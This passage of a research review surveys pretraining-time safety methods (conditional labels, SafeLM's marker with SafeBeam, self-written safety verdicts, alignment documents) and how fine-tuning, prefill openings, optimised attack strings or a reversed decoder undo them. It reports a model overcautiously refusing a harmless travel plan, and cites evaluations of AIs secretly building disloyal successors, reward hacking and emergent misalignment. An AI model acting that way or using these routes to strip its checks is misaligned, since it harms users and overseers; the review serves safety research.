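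### Labels before the text

Earlier researchers had put control tokens, special symbols that describe a text, at the start of whole documents to influence what a model wrote. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, found that labeling each sentence, or each line of code, worked much better. An automatic scorer rates each of these segments in the pretraining data. Segments that reach a threshold get a token meaning "good", and the rest get one meaning "bad".

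The model then trains by ordinary next-token prediction on text that contains the labels. With *x*ᵢ for a segment and *c*ᵢ for its label, the quantity that training maximises splits into two parts:

**log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything earlier) + Σ log p(cᵢ | everything earlier)**

The first sum trains the model to predict good and bad text given the label, and the second trains it to predict the next label. To get good text, the user starts the prompt with the good label, and the software sets the probability of the bad label to zero so that the model can't switch to it.

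Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three separate tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding revealing personal information and following a style guide for Python code. For offensive language, labels reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so part of the improvement may be a closer fit to how that classifier scores toxicity. Discarding documents that scored badly also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than labels did on two of the three tasks.

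Their main result about fine-tuning is that introducing the labels earlier worked better. They took models that had already trained on plain text for half or nine-tenths of the data and trained them on labelled text for the rest. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model with labels for the second half and 0.0023 for the one with labels for the last tenth. However, the models that got labels earlier also trained on more labelled text. The models that got them later had a further disadvantage, because adding two unfamiliar tokens made a model worse for roughly its first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a third of the shortest run.

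These figures don't show whether a labelled model stays well behaved when someone trains it further on unlabelled text. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the toxicity model with labels scored 71.4, against 72.1 for the ordinary one. But the models only classify text in these tasks, so the scores measure ability rather than behaviour. An appendix includes a more relevant run, in which a model trained with labels for the first half of its training continued on unlabelled text. The researchers show the result as a single toxicity curve, without numbers or discussion.

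Conditional training also leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model. In the comments on a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, one of the researchers confirmed that the models tend to write toxic text when given the bad label. They don't always do so, because only about the safest 5% of sentences had the good label and much of the text with the bad label was harmless.

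A commenter suggested deleting the bad label before release so that an attacker would have to rediscover it. This would probably be a weak barrier, because a label inside the model is just one list of numbers, which an attacker could relearn from examples of toxic text.

### Labels that the model predicts

SafeLM learns to predict its marker instead of being given it in advance. The marker appears only in harmful passages, so the probability the model assigns to it works as a running estimate of how harmful the text is becoming. Maini and colleagues tried putting the marker at 3%, 5% and 10% of the positions in those passages, chosen at random, and 5% gave the lowest attack success. They also included some marked examples in post-training so that the model would keep treating the marker as a warning.

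The steering software, SafeBeam, is a form of beam search, which keeps several partial responses going at once. At each step, SafeBeam:

1. extends every partial response with its most likely next tokens
2. checks how likely the marker would be to come straight after each extension
3. discards the half of the extensions with the highest marker probabilities
4. keeps the most likely of the remaining extensions and repeats the process.

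Suppose there are four extensions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the marker's probability after each is 9%, 6%, 2% and 1%. An ordinary beam search that keeps two would choose the first two. SafeBeam keeps the last two, because the marker is less likely after them. It compares the extensions only with each other, so if all of them are harmful, it still keeps the half with the lowest marker probabilities.

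Even after benign fine-tuning of SafeLM on GSM8K, SafeBeam cut the model's attack success rate to less than half the rate with ordinary generation. The model could evidently still recognise much harmful text, and that ability must be in its weights. However, the attack success rate falls only when SafeBeam is running.

Maini and colleagues also argue that the marker must be present from pretraining. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model that had the marker in pretraining and about 30% for one where it was introduced only in instruction tuning. But the second model had standard pretraining, while the 8% figure matches the full SafeLM recipe, which also includes rewritten text and refusals. The two models therefore seem to differ in several ways, and the marker's timing may explain only part of the 22-point gap.

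Sam and colleagues give better evidence on timing, because their models all had the same kinds of safety data and differed in when it began. With SafeBeam, the model that had the safety data, including the markers, from the start of pretraining was the safest both before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With ordinary generation, a somewhat later start often did better. The researchers suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, and that longer training strengthens that link.

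Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations support this explanation. Starting early had a much clearer advantage when the safety data included markers, and this pattern held after instruction tuning. Labels can therefore change how a model represents harmful text, as well as give the decoder a signal to use. The team did not repeat this test after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

When the researchers searched for strings of characters that would make each model comply with harmful requests, SafeBeam resisted the attack better in models whose safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining than in models that got it earlier. Starting earlier also made SafeBeam refuse harmless requests slightly more often, although more of the answers it gave were helpful.

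### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tried to remove the need for a special decoder by having the model write its own safety checks. They call the method Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small safety classifier then judged each segment, and they inserted its verdict straight after the text. With the special markers written as words, a shortened passage might read:

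> "Most front doors have a lock with five pins. VERDICT: SAFE. To rob a house while the owners sleep, start with the back door. VERDICT: UNSAFE, NON-VIOLENT CRIME. END OF TEXT."

Each verdict applies to the passage just before it, whereas SafeLM's marker can appear before the harmful words it refers to. The model can therefore check its own output during ordinary generation, and the end-of-text token after an unsafe verdict teaches it to stop writing.

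Li and colleagues trained their main models, which have 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In post-training, they put the same kind of verdicts into the example responses and began each response with a verdict on the user's request. Their baseline used the same pretraining text and post-training data without the verdicts.

The verdicts made the base model safer before any post-training. It continued 2.9% of a set of harmful texts, compared with 9.9% for the baseline. The verdicts had little effect on general ability. The model averaged 46.8% on six tests, and the baseline averaged 47.6%. After post-training, the model answered 96% of harmless requests helpfully, slightly more than the baseline.

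Ordinary post-training seems to have cancelled the base model's advantage. Li and colleagues compared models that had verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither, and attacked them without changing their weights. In one attack, they wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful response and let the model continue. In the other, they added an optimised string of characters to harmful requests from two collections. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

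| Verdicts in | Harmful opening | Added string, DirectHarm4 | Added string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training used them too. With verdicts in pretraining only, the model was no safer than one that had never seen them, and on one collection it was much less safe. It may still have been able to judge text if asked, but this no longer made its own responses safer. This matters for released base models because many people who download one will give it ordinary instruction tuning, without verdicts.

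### Fine-tuning the model that checks itself

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on benign data (GSM8K) and on adversarial data (330 harmful instructions with harmful responses). They measured how often each model complied with the requests in DirectHarm4. Their judge, a language model, counted even vague or partial willingness to help as compliance, so a high rate does not mean that these small models gave useful instructions.

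The researchers assumed that the attacker can reach the model only through a company's fine-tuning service, so the company could protect it in two ways. For every model, they mixed about 30 examples from its original post-training into the attacker's data. For the model with verdicts, they also changed the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, to end with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model had to start by judging the request.

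With both aids, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after benign fine-tuning and with 7% of them after adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the compliance rates of the baseline and SafeLM above 75%. SafeLM's rate still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam, the right decoder for its marker, so the marker gave only limited help against this attack.

The baseline is a fairer comparison than SafeLM, which had six times as much pretraining and different post-training. SafeLM also refused harmless requests more often here than in Maini and colleagues' own test. For example, it refused to write a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate.

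Li and colleagues also tested the model without the two aids, which is closer to the situation with open weights. Its compliance rate rose to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and 79.5% after adversarial fine-tuning. It had stopped writing verdicts, because the new training data contained none. The adversarial rate is about as high as the baseline's, even though the baseline still had its 30 examples. The benign rate is harder to interpret, because the team does not report how the baseline performs without those examples.

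A more elaborate version, which added a short hint to each verdict about how the next passage would follow from the last, did not solve the problem. This model resisted attacks through the prompt, complying with only 0.3% of requests when given a harmful opening. But after fine-tuning on GSM8K without verdicts in the data, its compliance rate on DirectHarm4 rose from zero to 33.5%.

### What stays in the weights

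Pretraining with verdicts had a lasting effect. Li and colleagues compared a model trained with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with one that learned to write them only in post-training. Both withstood benign fine-tuning in the company's setting. Under adversarial fine-tuning, the second model soon stopped writing verdicts, while the first continued for longer. The first model was also better at judging responses, recognising 91% of unsafe ones compared with 80% for the second.

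The advantage in judging text may shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues trained models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Those trained on verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size but did not catch up.

All three methods also depend on choices that the person running the model makes:

| Method | What the model learns | What has to happen when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues' labels | How good and bad text differ | The user supplies the good label and the software blocks the bad one |
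| SafeLM's marker | Which text is likely to be harmful | SafeBeam discards the continuations most likely to lead to the marker |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | To judge its own text and stop if it is unsafe | The software lets the model write verdicts and, after fine-tuning, may have to prompt for them |

A company that keeps its weights private can make sure that the steps in the last column are followed. With downloaded weights, a user can generate text without SafeBeam or start from the bad label. A user could also easily switch off verdicts, without fine-tuning, by setting the probability of the marker that opens them to zero, as Korbak and colleagues did to block the bad label. The model might still refuse direct requests because of its post-training, but it would no longer check what it was writing.

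Labels could even help an attacker. An attacker can prompt with the bad label to request the unwanted text directly, and could reverse SafeBeam's rule to keep the continuations that the model scores as most harmful. None of the three teams tested a reversed decoder, so it is unclear how much it would help an attacker who can already fine-tune on harmful examples.

The adversarial results for open weights are poor. Li and colleagues' model lost its protection when they removed the company's two aids. After O'Brien and colleagues' attack, a SafeLM model, apparently one trained with the marker, was as compliant as its standard counterpart.

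Labels are more promising for people who want to keep a model safe while adapting it. Suppose a school takes a model that was pretrained with safety labels and fine-tunes it on mathematics problems. It could mix in 30 of the developer's examples and use the recommended template with almost no extra work. In Li and colleagues' test, those two steps reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with from about a fifth to none. The developer would have to publish the examples and the template along with the weights, and the school would have to know it needed them.

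## Training documents about AI behaviour, tested after benign fine-tuning

Pretraining text from the web also describes AI systems, in novels about murderous robots, research papers on deceptive AI and news reports about both. A base model that is told it is an AI might behave like the AIs described in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models that differed only in their text about AI. The added documents describe what an AI does when it has a chance to deceive its developers or gain power, rather than teaching refusals as SafeLM's do.

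### Four models with different reading about AI

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage like the annealing in *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model started from a *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint. For the filtered model, the team removed 9.3% of the pretraining data by cutting documents that contained terms such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of their tokens, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

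Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. One of the examples of good behaviour in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* outlines a film in which an AI called Astra checks code written by another AI and chooses truth over deception.

Tice and colleagues measured the effect with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the model's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action,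 averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options. A model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%.

These are the rates on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. The last two columns differ in the instruction at the start of the prompt.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
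|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, even on 1,503 further questions for which the team had written no documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to what guessing would produce, and the misaligned documents raised the rate only to about 50%. They made no difference on the further questions.

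All four models went through the same post-training, first on more than two million example conversations and then on preferred and rejected responses. The model trained on aligned documents kept most of its advantage. The model trained on misaligned documents ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen a lot of it. The aligned documents somewhat reduced general ability. After post-training, the model trained on them averaged 45% on seven tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

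### What benign fine-tuning did

In Appendix G, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on 1.86 million harmless conversations (728 million tokens). The data were general multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks. If post-training had only hidden what the models learned earlier, this training might have returned each model to its base rate.

After benign fine-tuning, the models' misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, whatever their pretraining data. The team had first reported in a draft that the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents returned to their base rates, while the filtered model and the one with aligned documents improved. That result came from a run of about 120 million tokens. It did not appear again with more data and a slightly different mixture, and the team withdrew the claim.

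Post-training had changed most of the models' rates only slightly, so benign fine-tuning had little to reverse. With the "AI assistant" prompt, the unfiltered model's rate had changed by less than four points and the filtered model's by less than one. Only the model trained on misaligned documents had changed much, from 51% to 27%, and its rate did not return to the earlier level, which is the best evidence here against reversion. The aligned model's low rate also held, which is the more useful finding for anyone hoping to build in safety.

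The test was fairly gentle, though. The models had seen the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training, and the fine-tuning started from post-trained models, not base models, as in the SafeLM experiments. The result doesn't conflict with the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on school mathematics, because choosing between two described actions is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request.

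### Content or timing

The protection may persist mostly because of what the documents contain, rather than because they were included in pretraining. If so, a developer could get similar protection by briefly training an ordinary base model on the same documents. Tice and colleagues partly tested this by adding the aligned documents at different times. The table gives rates after post-training, with the "AI assistant" prompt, on the questions that had matching documents.

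| When the model saw the aligned documents | Tokens of aligned documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| In a short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |

These results mostly support the objection. The model given the documents latest in training received a tenth as many, but after post-training it scored within two points of the model given them throughout. The midtraining-only model did worse than both, so starting earlier did not consistently help. Each version was trained only once, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

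Even the latest of these additions came before post-training, and the team did not try adding the documents to a finished assistant. One reason they give for acting before post-training is that a model that starts with good tendencies may be less likely to pick up a bad goal early on and then hide it. They did not test this, and it would not be a reason to add the documents at the beginning of pretraining rather than the end. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that alignment improvements from rewarding beneficial traits after pretraining also persisted better under harmful fine-tuning, which is another sign that an early start is not essential.

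The content of the documents seems to matter a great deal. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test. The researchers think this is because too much of a novel is plot and scenery. The main documents may also have worked because they were so close to the test questions. The further questions are only a partial check on this, since they have the same format and cover similar risks.

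### Whether ordinary post-training removes the effect

The sample question about a successor was based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before Tice and colleagues' study, the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, responds to the complaint that such stories might make AI misaligned. The group argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Its example is Claude, which behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like a robot from science fiction. The group expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

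AI Futures Project cites as evidence a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often reward hacks, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. The model then reward hacked more. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced this tendency, and only training on the format of answers left much of it in place. AI Futures Project adds that the model was trained on these documents in concentrated form, which should have a stronger effect than the same text scattered through a web crawl.

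In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered model was still 24 to 29 points more misaligned than the model trained with aligned documents after identical post-training. But the post-training safety data mainly covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and not AIs deceiving people or seeking power. A developer who trained directly against those behaviours might close the gap. Two other open models of similar size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, scored 13.0% and 13.6% with the "AI assistant" prompt, about the same as the model trained with aligned documents. Their training differed in many ways, but their scores show that a model can reach this level without those documents.

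OpenAI tested the objection more directly in March 2026. Its researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either aligned or misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. A third copy saw neither set. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on aligned documents still did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On tests that gave the model chances to cheat or falsify records while acting as an agent, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

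Surprisingly, in ordinary chat both kinds of document generally left the model as aligned as the untreated copy or more so, and on most tests the kind of document made little difference. The researchers suggest that the documents may make AI alignment more prominent to the model. That would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that their post-trained model did well after training on misaligned documents.

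Anthropic has had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the written principles that Claude is meant to follow. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefits of this training could last through later reinforcement learning. In separate work, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended behaviour, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of alignment training. The combination beat alignment training alone at every number of examples tested.

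AI Futures Project therefore seems right that post-training can remove much of the effect, but wrong if it means this always happens. In the more favourable Anthropic comparison, later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's later training was unrelated to alignment, and the effect mostly faded except on questions close to the documents. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights may well train against that behaviour.

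### Fine-tuning towards bad behaviour

In one test of this kind, in Appendix I, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on ordinary requests paired with harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Earlier research had found that such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. All four models developed it, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the model pretrained with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

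Later experiments suggest that a very small amount of opposing data can override this kind of training. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later conflicted with the cheapest option, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

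The charter was an artificial setting, and the team ran most versions only once. But the pattern held across several model sizes and amounts of midtraining, and changing the fine-tuning examples generally had more effect than adding documents.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model said and how it responded to training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was already an assistant rather than a base model, on about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped the model could then learn to exploit faulty coding tests without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, while models not trained on the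 documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The most positive result depends on whoever does the fine-tuning adding a special marker to every prompt, which an attacker would have no reason to do. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only when the marker is present. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the marker in every prompt, and tested it without the marker. It gave misaligned responses to 17% of prompts on unrelated subjects, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but not the documents. The method did not work reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and telling the model during fine-tuning that it was meant to give bad advice worked at least as well.

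Tice and colleagues did not try the most obvious attack, which is to take the model trained on aligned documents and train it further on the misaligned ones. They published both sets, so an attacker would not have to write any. In their timing experiments, adding 500 million tokens of misaligned documents after midtraining raised the unfiltered base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 74%. The aligned model might resist this better, but they do not report how much training it would take to make it misaligned.

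## Why missing knowledge and trained behaviour respond differently to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked both kinds of safeguard. Their filtered models still had less knowledge than the baseline after a long attack, while a SafeLM model lost its advantage in a much shorter one. They offer an explanation for the difference but call it speculation.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the explanation has four steps:

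1. Precise facts, such as what a particular viral enzyme does, come from a small share of the training documents.
2. Removing those documents therefore keeps most of the facts out of the model.
3. To restore the facts, an attacker has to find text that contains them and train the model on it.
4. Toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request need no precise facts. A model that can write ordinary sentences can already insult someone or start to answer, so a few examples are enough to bring the behaviour out.

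The first two steps of the argument fit the biothreat results, where a filter that removed only 1–2% of documents had more than half the effect of the strongest filter. They are less plausible for general skills. Writing malicious software relies on ordinary programming, which few developers would want to filter out, so the argument may not extend from biology to hacking.

The last two steps depend on what the model learns from each training example. Ten examples of answering harmful requests all train the same behaviour, which the model can apply to requests it has never seen. If the model is instead trained on ten papers about ten different proteins, it learns a separate set of facts from each paper and very little about an eleventh protein.

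The attacker's main expense may therefore be data. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. They estimate that collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. But once someone publishes a collection, other attackers can use it for free, so missing knowledge is hard to restore only while good data about it is hard to find. Viral sequences are already public, and restoring the filtered protein models cost less than $100.

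The evidence for the hypothesis is also indirect. The biology models had four times as many parameters as SafeLM, and the two attacks differed in length, data and scoring. A cleaner test would be to build both safeguards into one model and attack each with the same amount of training.

### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

If harmful behaviour doesn't depend on rare documents, removing harmful text may not help much and could even make things worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

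The researchers tested activation steering. They found directions in the model's activations that separate toxic text from harmless text, and pushed the activations away from the toxic side as the model wrote. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful language, fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

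| Correction | Clean data only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan posts started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every correction. Strong steering damaged its general writing, raising its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65 and still made the model less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering. With most corrections, the benefit of training on 4chan posts levelled off or shrank once they made up more than 10–15% of the data.

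Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions in which to represent them, so some have to share. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, then:

**entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j**

A value near 1 means that changing one concept also changes another. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A language model trained on little abusive text might similarly store toxicity close to slang or anger, so that suppressing one also affects the others. After the larger models were trained on 4chan, simple classifiers did become slightly better at recognising toxic text from the models' activations.

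This experiment measures how easily a developer can correct a model, but the team did not fine-tune the corrected models to see whether the improvement lasted. Steering is applied while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off and get the more toxic model. A clearly separated direction might also help someone steer the model towards abuse, though the team did not test that.

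O'Brien and colleagues accept the finding for dispositions but not for knowledge, and the studies of dispositions mostly support them. SafeLM's developers got a less safe model when they removed every document with any sign of harm. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI added little once they had included documents about well-behaved AIs, and the difference largely disappeared after post-training. The included documents often describe an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it, so the model still reads about the bad action.

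### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer who filters a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data may still want the model to refuse questions about it. Filtering might make this harder, because the model would not recognise which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this on their largest models after chat training. They trained each model to refuse medical questions with a single sentence and to answer general requests normally, then counted refusals on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

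The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model that had read medical words without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly, refusing general requests almost as often as medical ones.

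Rathi and Radford suggest that the first model learned to distinguish material it had trained on from material it had not. This is easier than distinguishing toxic from harmless text, because toxic remarks mostly use common words. A model trained on polite text has seen nearly all the words in an insult, though not in that combination, whereas a model trained without medical tokens has rarely, if ever, seen the name of a drug. Document filtering may work less well because it leaves medical words scattered through other pages, which would make the two kinds of material harder to tell apart, but the researchers do not test this explanation.

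A simple classifier trained on a filtered model's activations could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as one trained on the baseline's. It did much worse at separating papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to answer questions about strokes but refuse those about viruses.

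If these refusals depend on medicine being unfamiliar, fine-tuning on medical papers could weaken them while restoring the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford attacked their filtered models in a separate experiment, but not the versions trained to refuse.

### Working out harmful answers from safe facts

In the second step of their argument, O'Brien and colleagues assume that a model can't reconstruct what the filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues, who developed Safety Reflection Pretraining, built an artificial environment called MedSafetyWorld to test this. It contains 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 health effects they cause. Because the compounds are invented, a model can learn about them only from the training text.

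Each fact can be stated forwards, from compound to effect, or in reverse, from effect to compound. The researchers treat only reversed facts about dangerous effects as harmful, because someone who asks which drug causes heart failure may be planning a poisoning, while someone who asks what a drug does may be worried about side effects.

For example, one training passage reports that a compound called glynervoxil causes acute appetite loss. The researchers count this passage as safe, but they would count it as harmful if it started from acute appetite loss and named glynervoxil as a cause. Their filter keeps the original and removes passages that go from a harmful effect to a compound. It also keeps passages that go from a safe effect to a compound, so the model still gets plenty of practice at naming a compound from its effect.

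The team pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens and trained each to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models by supplying the opening of a response, and separately by fine-tuning them on 5,000 harmless examples. An attack counted as successful only if the model named a correct compound, so the model needed both the knowledge and the willingness to answer.

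| Treatment of pretraining data | Supplied opening | Benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reversed facts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reversed facts rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All text about dangerous effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful reversed facts removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model could answer many harmful questions even though it had never read the answers in that form. Rewriting worked less well than removal, probably because the rewritten text still linked the dangerous effect to the compound. The verdicts worked best without loss of useful knowledge. However, in experiments with real web text, Li, Tang and colleagues showed that adversarial fine-tuning removes this protection when nobody reminds the model to write verdicts.

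Removing all text about dangerous effects worked, but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because some permitted questions are about side effects and this model had no text to learn them from. The same problem would arise in real medicine, where doctors need to know which drugs can damage the heart.

These results fit the distinction between knowledge and disposition better than they first appear to. The filter removed only one way of stating the link between glynervoxil and appetite loss, and the refusal training covered the rest. Harmless fine-tuning then weakened the refusals and exposed knowledge the model already had, much as training on Wikipedia exposed the biology that circuit breaking had suppressed. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* were closer to the third row of the table, since they removed documents on the subject regardless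 of how the facts were arranged.

It is unclear how far the figures apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Li, Tang and colleagues describe the harmless examples in two ways, as safe questions that ask for a compound and as questions about the effect of two compounds taken together. If the first description is right, the fine-tuning trained almost exactly the skill the attack needed, so training on school mathematics might do less damage.

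For real filters, the main worry is that larger models may infer more from the data that remains. The team also built a version in which compounds cause intermediate changes in the body, and pairs of these changes cause the final effect. A model given verdicts only in post-training still answered up to 64.2% of the harmful questions when the opening was supplied. Fine-tuning in this version was too unstable to measure.

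### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that refusals are fragile because safety training uses far less text than pretraining. When further fine-tuning disturbs a model, they argue, it tends to keep what it learned from the larger dataset and lose what it learned from the smaller one. They call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

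Their mathematics treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Write |*D*₁| for the size of the pretraining data and |*D*₂| for the size of the safety data. Let Δ*K* be the increase in the mismatch between the model's predictions and each dataset after a small disturbance. Then, approximately:

**|D₁| × ΔK₁ = |D₂| × ΔK₂**

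If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the model's fit to the safety data worsens 1,000 times as much. The derivation assumes that the fine-tuning set is much smaller than the safety data, and it treats all the data as one pool, regardless of the order of training.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training loss was always lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier one's outputs, though in one comparison the difference was very small (0.1719 versus 0.1721).

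They also fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Larger models, and models with more pretraining, also deteriorated faster at first. But training on bad examples directly pushes a model towards bad behaviour, so this is weaker evidence of a drift back to pretraining than the same result with neutral data would be.

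### What elasticity predicts for safety learned in pretraining

If this account is right, safety built into pretraining should last longer than safety added afterwards, because it comes from the larger dataset. Fine-tuning on harmless data should return a model roughly to its behaviour as a base model, whether that was good or bad.

Two earlier results fit this explanation well. Training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking but did not restore biology knowledge in the filtered models, whose pretraining data contained little biology. SafeLM's safety lead over its standard counterpart was about as large after fine-tuning on school mathematics as before post-training.

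Tice and colleagues looked for the same drift and found none, even in the model that post-training had changed most. One possible reason is that they post-trained on about 4 billion tokens, which in the spring analogy is a much stiffer spring than a few thousand examples.

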